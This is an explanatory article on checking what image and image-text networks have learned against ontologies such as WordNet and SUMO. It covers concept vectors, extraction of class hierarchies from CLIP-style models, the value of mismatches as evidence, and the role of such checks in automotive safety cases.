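# Checking what a neural network has learned against human-written ontologies

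## Ontologies, qualitative models and the representations inside a network

Checking a neural network against an ontology means comparing how the network relates concepts with how people have described the same relations. A network's developers choose its architecture and data, and training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The network comes to treat some things as alike and others as different, but nobody writes that grouping down. Computer scientists have spent decades writing such groupings by hand as ontologies, which are formal lists of the concepts and relations in a domain, with logical statements that constrain them. They have also written qualitative models, which describe how a system behaves without exact numbers.

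The proposal to check a network's representations against ontologies and qualitative models is fairly recent in this form. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) ask whether a network's learned knowledge is consistent with existing ontologies and qualitative models. They suggest that the comparison could supply criteria for checking networks in safety-critical or ethically critical applications, and they call their method a first step. The idea draws on logic and the study of network internals, two fields with separate vocabularies.

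### What an ontology is

In philosophy, an ontology is a system of categories that accounts for some view of the world. In computer science, it is something engineers build, which Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, described as a vocabulary for some part of reality plus a set of explicit assumptions about what the words mean. The assumptions usually take the form of a theory in first-order logic, the logic of "for every", "there is", "and" and "not". The words enter the theory as predicates, which are true or false of things. A predicate with one open place, such as Cat(x), is a concept, and one with two, such as PartOf(x, y), is a relation. Keser and colleagues write this definition as a pair (V, A), where V is the set of concepts and relations and A is the set of assumptions about them.

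CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures, gives a domain of manageable size. It has ten classes with 6,000 pictures each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The labels are flat, so nothing in the collection records that a cat has more in common with a dog than with a truck. An ontology for it might take the ten names as concepts, add Animal, Mammal and Vehicle, and state how they connect. The connection that matters most here is the is-a relation:

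Cat is-a Animal ⇔ ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x))

"Cat is-a animal" means that every cat is an animal. The reverse is not true, since plenty of animals are not cats. These links can be chained, so if every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, then every cat is an animal. Enough of them form a hierarchy, and its most specific classes, here the ten CIFAR-10 classes, are called leaf classes.

Ordinary English also uses "is a" to put an individual into a class, as in "Felix is a cat", which doesn't relate two classes to each other. People who write ontologies do confuse the two uses. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023) lists such problems in Wikidata, the collaborative knowledge base that serves Wikipedia. Its contributors had entered "scientist" both as a subclass of person and as an instance of profession. They had also made "method" and "technique" subclasses of each other,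 one of 47 such pairs. By the formula above, that would give the two classes exactly the same members.

A hierarchy alone gives a network very little to contradict. If the ontology contains only is-a statements, then an object that is both a cat and a truck breaks none of them. Someone has to add the exclusion:

∀x ¬(Animal(x) ∧ Vehicle(x))

That is, nothing is both an animal and a vehicle. Classes that exclude each other in this way are disjoint.

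Even with many such axioms, an ontology only loosely constrains what its terms mean. Guarino distinguished the ontology from the conceptualization, which is its writers' view of the world, and argued that axioms can only approximate that view. They rule out some absurd readings but usually allow unintended ones. In the small CIFAR-10 ontology, cat and dog have the same parents and the same exclusions, so every axiom would still hold if the two words were swapped throughout. Agreement with an ontology is therefore weaker than agreement about what its words mean. Richer axioms narrow the gap, but they take more work to write and make automated reasoning harder.

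Guarino also marked off an ontology from the rest of a knowledge base. "Every cat is an animal" belongs to the ontology because a community of users takes it to be always true, given what the words mean. "The cat in this picture is asleep" describes a passing state of affairs. When researchers compare a network with an ontology that people wrote, that ontology is the reference ontology. (Guarino used the phrase more narrowly, for detailed ontologies that people consult now and then.)

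### The ontologies that researchers use

Five resources come up again and again, and they differ a good deal in strictness.

ConceptNet is the loosest of these resources. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe it in *ConceptNet 5.5* as a graph of more than 8 million words and phrases, joined by over 21 million weighted, labelled links such as (dog, HasA, tail). The links fall into 36 core relations. Volunteers and players of online games supplied part of the data. The nodes are mostly plain words, so "lead" has one node for all its meanings.

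WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets, one per meaning, and arranges the noun meanings from general to specific. This gives it a usable is-a hierarchy, but Suchanek and colleagues point out that it does not define properties for its classes.

YAGO is a knowledge base that takes its facts and finer classes from Wikidata and places them under a small set of upper classes. Version 4.5 holds 132 million facts and 41 upper classes. Its developers enforce constraints on the data, declare nearly all the top classes disjoint, and report that the result is logically consistent. But a lower class such as "General aviation monoplane with 1 tractor-piston-propeller engine" is meant to inform human readers and has no formal definition.

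SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, covers very general concepts, and its extensions cover particular fields. All of it is written in a logical language called SUO-KIF. According to the project's site, *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)*, SUMO and its extensions contain about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, and there is a mapping to all of WordNet. Cyc, one of the oldest projects of this kind, is the company Cycorp's decades-long attempt to write common sense in predicate logic.

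A mismatch between a neural network and an is-a axiom in SUMO matters much more than a mismatch with an IsA link in ConceptNet, because the axiom applies to every instance of a class, while the link is a weighted association between two words.

### Description logic, OWL and missing statements

No program can decide, for every statement in full first-order logic, whether it follows from a set of axioms. A program can do this for most description logics, which are fragments of first-order logic. The best-known description logics are those of OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium made a standard in 2004 and revised in 2009. In description logic, the is-a statement is written simply as Cat ⊑ Animal. A program called a reasoner takes a file of such statements and derives what follows from them. Suppose the file states that cats are animals, that trucks are vehicles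 and that no animal is a vehicle. If someone then records object 17 as both a cat and a truck, the reasoner reports a contradiction.

Reasoners follow different conventions for handling missing statements. Suppose an ontology contains "cat is-a animal" and "dog is-a animal", but its writers forgot frogs. On the open-world reading, which OWL uses, it is unknown whether a frog is an animal. On the closed-world reading, which ordinary databases use, anything the ontology neither states nor implies is false, so a frog is not an animal. If a network groups frogs with cats and dogs, the closed-world reading makes this a mismatch, a point where the structure read from the network differs from the reference. There is no mismatch on the open-world reading, because the ontology leaves open whether frogs are animals.

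### Qualitative models

An ontology lists the things in a domain and the relations between them. A qualitative model describes how a system behaves, using categories, signs and directions of change instead of the numbers an engineer's model would use. A qualitative model needs an ontology to define the things it describes.

Take a water tank with a tap above it and a drain at the bottom. The level has three possible values (empty, partly full, full) and three possible directions (rising, steady, falling). While the tank is partly full, one rule covers the change:

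direction of the level = sign of (inflow − outflow)

With the tap open and the drain shut, the level rises from empty through partly full to full. It cannot skip the middle value or fall. If the drain is also open, the signs of the two flows are not enough to determine whether the level rises, holds or falls. Predicting that also requires knowing which flow is larger. A numerical model would need the width of the tank and the flow rates, but it could predict when the tank overflows.

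Such a model is coarse, but it can still catch errors in the direction of change. A network whose predicted water levels are always two centimetres off could agree with the qualitative model. A network that predicts a falling level with the tap open and the drain shut has the physics wrong, however small its average error. Qualitative reasoning, the field that builds these models, has formal notations for systems larger than a tank.

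### Representations and concept vectors

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. For an input x, the activations of a layer with n units form a vector, which is a list of n numbers. This vector is the network's internal representation of x at that layer, and one can picture it as a point in n-dimensional space. In image networks, early layers tend to respond to colours and textures, and later layers to shapes and whole objects.

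None of the n numbers has a label. To find "cat" among them, researchers look for a concept vector, a point or direction in the layer's space that they take to stand for the concept. They can average the representations of many cat pictures, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation, and use its weights as the vector. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

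Distances between these vectors carry some meaning. Keser and colleagues recall a well-known finding from language networks, that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". To compare two vectors a and b, many researchers use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, suppose the vector for cat is (4, 1), dog is (3, 2) and truck is (1, 4). The similarity is then 0.94 between cat and dog and 0.47 between cat and truck. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so smaller values mean the vectors are more similar.

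Much of the difficulty in comparing a network with an ontology comes from the difference between similarity and the is-a relation. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so cat is as close to animal as animal is to cat, whereas the is-a relation holds in only one direction. Similarity also comes in degrees, while an is-a statement is either true or false. Keser and colleagues observe that the relations researchers had so far extracted from networks were mostly similarities of this kind, so getting a hierarchy from them requires a further step.

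### Image-text models and zero-shot classification

An image-text model maps pictures and written descriptions into one shared vector space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the usual example. Its developers trained it on images paired with text so that a picture and its own description would have similar vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. Researchers can therefore get concept vectors easily, for example by entering "a photo of a cat" and using the resulting vector to represent the concept. The match between text and image is only approximate, and Keser and colleagues warn that even training a model explicitly to align the two does not guarantee a good match.

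The shared space also lets the model classify pictures without any training on the classes in question, which is why the method has the name zero-shot classification. For CIFAR-10 one writes ten descriptions, from "a photo of an airplane" to "a photo of a truck", and computes their ten vectors once. Each new picture x then gets a vector of its own, and the predicted class is the one whose description lies nearest:

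predicted class = the c among the ten for which d(text vector of c, image vector of x) is smallest

Here d is the cosine distance. Wording affects the result, and CLIP's developers recommend the "a photo of" form over the bare class name because the model learned from captions. The output is always one of the ten leaf classes, so it does not show whether the model treats cats and dogs as two kinds of the same thing. Researchers have to look for that in the arrangement of the vectors.

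### Proof, testing and validation

"Verification" covers activities of very different strength. A formal proof establishes that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, one could prove that changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular truck picture by less than 1% will never make a network relabel it. The set must have an exact mathematical description, which "every picture of a truck" lacks. A reasoner also produces proofs, but only about the ontology. It can prove that "cat is-a animal" follows from the axioms, but this is not evidence about any network.

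Testing against a specification is more modest. It checks whether the network's behaviour or representations agree with the specification on a finite number of inputs. Suppose a network classifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures without once confusing an animal with a vehicle. If those pictures were a random sample of the pictures the network will be used on, one could be 95% confident that its true rate of such confusions is below about 0.03%. The test gives no such bound for other kinds of pictures.

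Validation means checking whether the specification itself was the right one. A biologist's hierarchy groups horses and frogs together as animals and puts trucks elsewhere. For a car's braking system, though, a horse on the road is far more like a truck than like a frog. A network could pass every test against the biological hierarchy and still group things badly for braking, and further tests against the same hierarchy would not reveal the problem.

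Researchers do not always distinguish these terms clearly. Keser and colleagues use "validation" for a person's inspection of a hierarchy extracted from a network and "verification" for testing the network directly against a given ontology, but they define neither term. By the definitions above, both activities count as testing whenever the ontology serves as the standard, and the choice of ontology still needs separate validation.

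## The argument for using an ontology as a check, and what a mismatch would show

A network can score well on labelled test pictures for bad reasons. Researchers who compare it with an ontology hope to catch this by looking at how the network groups things, as well as at how often it is right. Their argument has four premises:

1. The network has a concept structure, meaning that its internal representations bring some inputs together and keep others apart in ways that concepts and relations can describe.
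2. Researchers can read this structure, so the hierarchy or rules they extract are the ones the network works with.
3. The reference ontology is right for the task.
4. A network that departs from the right reference is more likely to make mistakes.

If all four premises are true, a mismatch is evidence of a fault in the network. Keser and colleagues' proposal depends on all four, though they do not set out the argument in this form.

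The argument's premises are open to several objections. Learned knowledge is opaque, which casts doubt on whether researchers can read its structure, and possibly on whether it has a single structure. Ontologies contain errors, gaps and disputed claims, so the reference may be wrong. A network may also work perfectly well with groupings that no person would choose, so a departure from the ontology may not lead to mistakes.

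### Biology or background

Keser and colleagues motivate the check with an example of four classes: frog, cat, dog and horse. A network could group them by biology, with the cat, dog and horse as mammals and the frog as an amphibian. It could also group them by the usual background of their photographs, with cats and dogs indoors and frogs and horses outdoors. Keser and colleagues call grouping by background a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

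Test accuracy may not show which split the network has learned. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so grass is as good a clue to "horse" in the test as in training. A network that relies on grass fails when a horse stands in a stable or a cat crosses a field, but the test set may contain very few such pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) makes the more general point that a system can match human accuracy while its errors come from completely different ways of processing the input.

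This kind of grouping occurs in practice. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that represented lizards similarly to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Image-text models may be especially prone to it. Keser and colleagues point out that things that appear in similar scenes also tend to appear in similar captions, so the text can reinforce the bias in the pictures.

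The result of such a check depends heavily on which classes are compared. Cats and dogs are neighbours in both the biological hierarchy and the one based on background, so comparing only those two would not reveal that a network groups classes by background. Adding horses can reveal this, because they belong with cats and dogs biologically but with frogs by background.

### Why learned knowledge is hard to read

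A neural network has no equivalent of a database schema, the list of tables and columns that shows what a database stores. When a network represents a picture, it usually spreads each concept across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Keser and colleagues note that such representations do not readily reveal which concepts the network has learned or how it reasons about them.

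Finding a concept in a network doesn't show how the network uses it. Suppose a probe can tell from some layer whether a picture shows hooves. That layer must contain the information, but later layers might classify the picture by the grass instead. A hierarchy that a researcher built from the hoof information would then look biologically sensible but describe nothing that affects the output.

There may also be no single structure to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of very small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so its whole behaviour is one image, and every hidden neuron's behaviour is also an image that a person can look at. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended experiment in evolving pictures. Kumar and colleagues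 trained another to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error. The two networks had radically different internal structures even though their outputs matched.

The evolved networks were fairly orderly and modular, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that one concept exists as several disconnected pieces, which the network uses in different contexts. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind them.

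If a large model were built like this, it might have one mechanism for horses in fields and another for horses in stables. Its hierarchy would then have no single place for "horse", and a concept vector averaged over all horse pictures would hide the split. This is a real worry for the first premise, but there is little evidence for it so far. The experiments used toy networks that each draw only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues present the harm to large models as a hypothesis.

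*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which builds on this work, acknowledges a recent suggestion that representations may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. But it argues that researchers who study network internals mostly describe representations and seldom evaluate them, because they assume that a network with low error must have good ones. Evaluating representations requires a standard for what makes one good. *Are UFOs Real?* looks for that standard in the regularity of the activation patterns, while researchers in this field look for it in an ontology.

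### What could produce a mismatch, or a false match

Suppose a check finds that a driver-assistance network groups horses with trucks instead of with dogs. The network may be at fault because it has learned that horses and trucks both appear in front of open sky, and it will then confuse them with other things that do. The method used to read the network's groupings may also be at fault. For example, Keser and colleagues represent a superclass by the average of its subclasses, but they concede that subclasses do not generally lie around their superclass in the way this requires. The ontology may be wrong if its writers left out a link or misplaced one. Or the network's grouping may be legitimate, since a horse and a truck are both large obstacles for the purpose of braking.

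Keser and colleagues write that a mismatch may show people an alternative solution or, "more probably", indicates a suboptimal one or a Clever Hans effect. They give no figures to support "more probably". A mismatch could also come from an error in reading the network or in the reference ontology. They don't list these causes alongside the others, although they discuss the weaknesses of their reading elsewhere.

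An engineer can often tell these explanations apart. If the mismatch disappears when the engineer reads the network in a second way, say from pictures of horses instead of the word "horse", that suggests the first reading was wrong. A domain expert can check the reference. To tell a faulty network from a legitimate alternative, the engineer has to test how the network behaves. Keser and colleagues suggest testing for background bias with inpainting, which replaces part of a picture with generated content. If the network stops recognizing horses when a city street replaces the sky, the grouping was a symptom of a fault. If accuracy stays high across many such changes, the grouping may be harmless.

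Agreement can also mislead, because a reference may be too coarse to expose the fault, as with the cats and dogs above, or may come from the same web text as the training data and share its errors. The method used to read concepts from the network can also produce a human-looking hierarchy by itself. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to which words occur together. The match with the hierarchy was much weaker in the middle layers of the language models Gemma and Llama than in Gemma's word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. So a check that takes its concept vectors from text could find "cat" next to "dog" because writers mention them together, regardless of how the model handles pictures.

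Readers can't tell whether 70% agreement with an ontology is impressive without a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives on shuffled labels or vectors. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, every kind of representation scored above its null baselines, including the weak middle-layer representations.

### How far to trust a flag

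How much a mismatch shows depends heavily on how common faults are and how often the check raises a false alarm. In an invented example, a team extracts 1,000 links from a network, such as "horse belongs with dog", and 100 of them are faulty, meaning they would lead to mistakes in use. The check flags 80% of the faulty links and 30% of the sound ones. That gives 80 correct flags and 270 false ones, so only about 23% of the 350 flags are right.

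In general, let p be the share of links that are faulty, d the share of faulty links that the check flags, and f the share of sound links that it flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Faulty links (p) | Faulty links flagged (d) | Sound links flagged (f) | Flags per 1,000 links | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 350 | 23% |
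| 10% | 100% | 30% | 370 | 27% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 125 | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | about 58 | 14% |

Catching every faulty link barely helps, because false flags still far outnumber correct ones. Cutting the false-flag rate from 30% to 5% raises the share of correct flags to 64%. With 10% faulty links and 80% detection, the false-flag rate must be below about 9% for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. The last row shows that the better the network is to begin with, the less likely a flag from the same check is to be correct.

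The false-flag rate depends largely on the ontology and how the team reads it. On the closed-world reading, every correct link that the ontology's writers forgot becomes a false flag. A team that reports only violations of strict axioms, such as "nothing is both an animal and a vehicle", would probably get fewer false flags but would also miss faults that break no axiom.

Even when only 23% of its flags mark real faults, the check is of some use for sorting. A reviewer who goes through the 350 flags looks at about a third of the links and finds 80 of the 100 faults. Of the 650 unflagged links, 20 (3%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all links. Whether the check is worth doing depends on how much effort it takes to investigate a flag. One mismatch is not enough reason to reject a network.

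### Whether an unhuman structure matters

The usual reason given for checking how a network groups things internally is that nobody can test it on every input it will meet, and its structure may predict how it will do on untested inputs. If its behaviour were known to be good on all of them, it is hard to see why the grouping would matter, since a network can reliably stop for horses without classing them as mammals.

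The largest piece of evidence for this reply comes from Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*. They took 75 models, of which 36 had learned from class labels and 39 from images with text, and looked at their mistakes on ImageNet, a large picture collection with 1,000 classes. For each mistake they measured how far the predicted class lay from the true one in the WordNet hierarchy:

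D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(N(y, y′))

Here y is the true class, y′ is the predicted class, N(y, y′) is the most specific class that contains both, and f measures how specific a class is. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane gives a small distance, because "bird" covers both. Mistaking it for a lion gives a larger distance. A model might make this mistake if it has learned to associate ostriches with grass.

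The average distance predicted accuracy on unusual pictures much better than accuracy on ImageNet did. Across four test sets that differ strongly from ImageNet, including sketches and objects in odd positions, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.96 in absolute value, compared with 0.09 to 0.52 for ImageNet accuracy. In one comparison, a standard ResNet-50 classifier scored 73% on ImageNet and the CLIP model with a similar architecture scored 58%. But CLIP's mistakes were closer to the correct class in WordNet, and on ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in drawings and other renditions, CLIP scored 56% and the standard classifier 36%.

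These results support only a limited conclusion. Shi and colleagues measured the models' outputs, not their internal representations. Within one family of models, ordinary accuracy was already a good predictor on most of the test sets, so much of the advantage comes from comparing label-trained models with image-text models. On ImageNet-v2, a new test set closely resembling the original, ordinary accuracy was a far better predictor (0.98 against 0.58). Hierarchies they built by clustering the models' own features also worked fairly well, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 on the four unusual test sets. Some of the predictive power therefore seems to come from using any reasonable grouping, whether or not people wrote it.

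Experiments that change a model's structure are more convincing than correlations. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They used it to label many ImageNet triplets, then fine-tuned other vision models on those labels. The fine-tuned models' representations of lizards moved away from those of fruit and closer to those of other animals. When the models had to learn classes from a single example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved on four benchmarks where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of each class, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures that models tend to get wrong. However, the standard was people's similarity judgments rather than an ontology, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the hierarchy.

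In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), models trained with the help of brain signals arranged 50 unfamiliar concepts much as WordNet does and handled abstract categories better, while models trained without those signals showed no such agreement with WordNet. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that vision models whose representations more closely resemble human brain activity tend to generalize better.

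By contrast, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 vision models on adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors. The models' average similarity to recordings from primate visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only under the weakest attack. Some individual benchmarks did predict robustness well, especially those that measure whether a model relies on shape or texture. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) found that tuning a multimodal language model towards human concepts slightly reduced its performance on general tasks.

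On balance, models that group things more as people do seem to perform better on unusual but natural pictures, but there is much less reason to expect them to resist deliberate attacks better. This gives the fourth premise some support as a tendency across models. It gives less support for treating a particular mismatch as a fault, because Shi and colleagues and Muttenthaler and colleagues compared whole models and did not count how many individual mismatches led to errors.

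### A place in a safety case

Evidence of this strength can still be useful in a larger argument, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. Carmakers build such arguments under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, lists problems with applying the traditional methods to neural networks: engineers have little field experience with networks, networks fail in new ways, and human auditors can hardly inspect them.

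Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, argue that the methods ISO 26262 recommends are not enough for neural networks, and offer a template for the missing part. It is a tree with "the system is acceptably safe to operate" at the top and more specific goals below. One of these is that the network probably has few systematic faults. Three further goals support it:

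- The network performs safely on a representative test set.
- It is robust against small changes to its input.
- It uses correct concepts and relations.

Comparing a network with an ontology would give evidence for the goal about concepts and relations. Schwalbe and Schels divide that goal further into whether the network uses the essential concepts and whether it reasons sensibly with them. For instance, a network that reads speed signs has to tell digits apart. Engineers can support the claim that a network reasons sensibly by extracting rules from it and judging them, or by checking it against rules they already have, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". The template still includes the test set and the robustness goal, so a good match with an ontology cannot replace either.

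Many rules that matter for safety mention things the network never outputs. One of Schwalbe's examples is "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A pedestrian detector typically has no output for eyes, so engineers must first find the concept in the internal representations. The word "usually" matters because a face on a billboard has eyes but isn't an obstacle. If a network breaks the rule on a single picture, engineers should look at the picture. If it breaks the rule often, they have to repair the network or show why the violations are harmless, for example with tests on new pictures.

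The template also relies heavily on human judgment. Schwalbe and Schels call an internal structure sensible if experts judge it beneficial or necessary for what the system is supposed to do. By that standard, experts on braking could accept a network that groups horses with trucks, even though the grouping would conflict with every biological ontology. They would have to write their reasons into the safety case, where an auditor could dispute them.

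## Extracting a class hierarchy from an image-text model and comparing it with a reference

Engineers who claim in a safety case that a network relates its classes sensibly must first put those relations in a form an expert can read. For image-text models, Keser and colleagues proposed clustering the model's vectors for a set of classes into a tree, then naming the branching points. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* and compared the trees from 13 models with three ontologies.

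### From class vectors to a named tree

The starting point is a list of leaf classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each leaf class one vector. This can be the average of the vectors for several descriptions of the class, the average for many pictures of it, or a mixture of the two.
2. Find the two classes whose vectors are closest and merge them into a cluster. Repeat with the remaining classes and clusters until only one cluster is left. Each merge creates a parent in the tree.
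3. Name each parent. A concept bank supplies candidate names, each with its own text vector, and the parent takes the name whose vector is nearest.

In the 2026 version, a parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, rescaled to length 1:

e(P) = m / ‖m‖, where m is the mean of e(C) over the children C of P

The distance between two clusters is the average cosine distance over all pairs of leaves, one from each cluster. Other common rules, such as taking the largest of those distances, can produce a different tree from the same vectors.

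The concept bank strongly affects how the parent classes are named. Keser and colleagues took their candidate names from ConceptNet and accepted any word linked to a leaf by HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty or MadeOf, so the parent of cat and dog could be named "mammal" or "indoors". They kept the list broad so that a name could capture whatever the classes have in common for the model. Schwalbe and colleagues used nouns and adjectives from WordNet and didn't let two parents share a name.

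The finished tree can also classify pictures. A program starts at the top, compares the picture's vector with those of the two child nodes, moves to the nearer one, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. The path, such as animal, mammal, cat, serves as an explanation of the answer.

### An example with four vectors

In an invented example, four unit vectors lie in a plane, each described by its angle: cat at 10°, dog at 20°, car at 80° and truck at 95°. Cat and dog are closest, so they merge first, with their parent at 15°. Car and truck merge next, with their parent at 87.5°. The last merge joins the two pairs. The text vectors for "animal" and "vehicle" presumably lie near the two parents, so the tree matches the one a biologist or a mechanic would draw.

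Now a picture arrives whose vector is at 50.5°.

| Compared with | Direction | Angle from the picture | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20° | 30.5° | 0.138 |
| Car | 80° | 29.5° | 0.130 |
| Parent of cat and dog | 15° | 35.5° | 0.186 |
| Parent of car and truck | 87.5° | 37° | 0.201 |

The nearest leaf is car, so ordinary zero-shot classification gives "car". But the animal parent is nearer than the vehicle parent, so descent through the tree goes to the animals and ends at "dog". The two methods disagree for every picture between 50° and 51.25° because the halfway line between the parents differs from the one between the nearest leaves. This range is narrow, but a tree over 1,000 classes has 999 parents, and each adds a boundary where the methods can disagree.

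### Assumptions, and trees from meaningless data

The procedure assumes that one vector is enough to represent a concept, that distance in the vector space reflects similarity of meaning, and that a parent lies at the mean of its children. Fractured representations like those Kumar and colleagues found in toy networks would violate the first assumption.

The "mean of its children" can be the average of a node's direct children or of all the leaves below it. If cat and dog merge first and horse joins them later, horse gets half the weight in the first average and a third in the second. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tried both on CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet classes and the WordNet hierarchy. The vectors violated the paper's condition for hierarchical structure in about 3% of cases with leaf averages and 4% with child averages,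 so the choice made little difference in this test.

A more serious problem is that clustering returns a tree for any data, including random vectors. The naming step then names every parent, because some word in the bank is always nearest. Four classes allow 15 trees, so if all were equally likely, one random tree in 15 would pair cat with dog and car with truck. Ten classes allow 34,459,425 trees, which makes an exact match by chance extremely unlikely, but partial matches are common and can only be judged against a baseline.

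*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* includes two baselines. Shuffling the WordNet hierarchy raised CLIP's violations from 3% to 33%, so the trained model matched the real hierarchy much better than chance. But an untrained CLIP model with random weights also did better than chance, with 28% violations on the real hierarchy and 57% on a shuffled one, probably because pictures of related things share colours and shapes. To attribute a match to learning, researchers therefore need to compare the trained model with an untrained one as well as with a shuffled hierarchy.

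Clustering also gives every parent exactly two children. CIFAR-10 has six animals, which an ontology could list directly under "animal". A binary tree needs five parents to join them, so the four below "animal" may have no counterpart in the ontology, yet each needs its own name. In one tree from the SigLIP model, bird and deer were grouped under "avifaunal", which means relating to the bird life of a region.

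### First results on CIFAR-10

Keser and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on the CIFAR-10 test images, using vectors derived from text for the leaves of the tree. They compared the accuracy of classifying images by descending the tree with that of direct zero-shot classification.

| Version of CLIP | Bare class name: direct | Bare class name: tree | "A photo of a …": direct | "A photo of a …": tree |
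|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For the two larger models, the tree's accuracy stays fairly close to that of the direct method. For ResNet-50, the direct method's accuracy hardly depends on the wording of the prompt, but the tree goes from poor to nearly as good as the direct method when the prompt puts "a photo of a" before the class name. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so the extracted tree depends on the prompt as well as the network. An engineer who reads it as the network's hierarchy could be looking at an effect of the wording.

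Two methods can have similar accuracies and still give different answers. ViT-L-14 is wrong on 5% of the pictures by the direct method and on 8% by descent, so the two methods could disagree on anywhere from 3% to 13% of the pictures, depending on how those errors overlap. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is only a proxy here and that a later experiment should compare the individual predictions.

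They also used the tree's accuracy to measure "human-alignedness", reasoning that if its answers often differ from human labels, the model's concepts probably differ from human concepts. But a tree that groups frogs with horses because their backgrounds look similar could still classify every picture correctly. The score also doesn't measure agreement with an ontology, because none was used to compute it.

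Keser and colleagues judged the structure itself by inspection. Trees with high accuracy also tended to look more sensible. The ResNet-50 tree with 46% accuracy first checked for "vehicle" and then for "meat", which they take as a sign that its decisions don't follow human reasoning. They may be right, but the problem could also be the name. When a bank includes parts, properties and materials, "meat" can be the nearest name for an ordinary group of animals.

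The figures are preliminary in another way. The team tried three distance measures and four rules for merging clusters, chose the settings that gave the best results, and did no cross-validation, which would have checked the choice on pictures that played no part in it. The accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high. (In a separate test, they wrote superclass names into the prompts, and accuracy fell sharply.)

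### Thirteen models and four sets of classes

Schwalbe and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 13 image-text models: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CUB (200 kinds of bird). For each model and dataset, they built one tree from image vectors, one from text vectors and one from a combination of the two, which makes 156 experiments.

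The evaluation separates faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the extracted tree reproduces what the network does, measured as tree accuracy divided by direct accuracy. Plausibility is how well the tree agrees with a reference ontology.

Faithfulness fell as the number of classes grew. Averaged over all models and kinds of leaf vector, it was 94% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100, 37% on CUB and 26% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, direct classification was right for about 68% of the pictures and descent for 18%. This is partly because the trees were deep. The longest path averaged 6 steps for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet, although a balanced tree over 1,000 classes needs only 10. If each decision were right 98% of the time, a picture that needed 51 decisions would reach its class 36% of the time.

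Many of these wrong turns happened well above the leaves. Schwalbe and colleagues also measured what fraction of the correct path each picture followed before going wrong, which averaged 39% on ImageNet. So for a large set of classes, the tree describes the model's classification poorly, and we learn little about the model's decisions by comparing the tree with an ontology.

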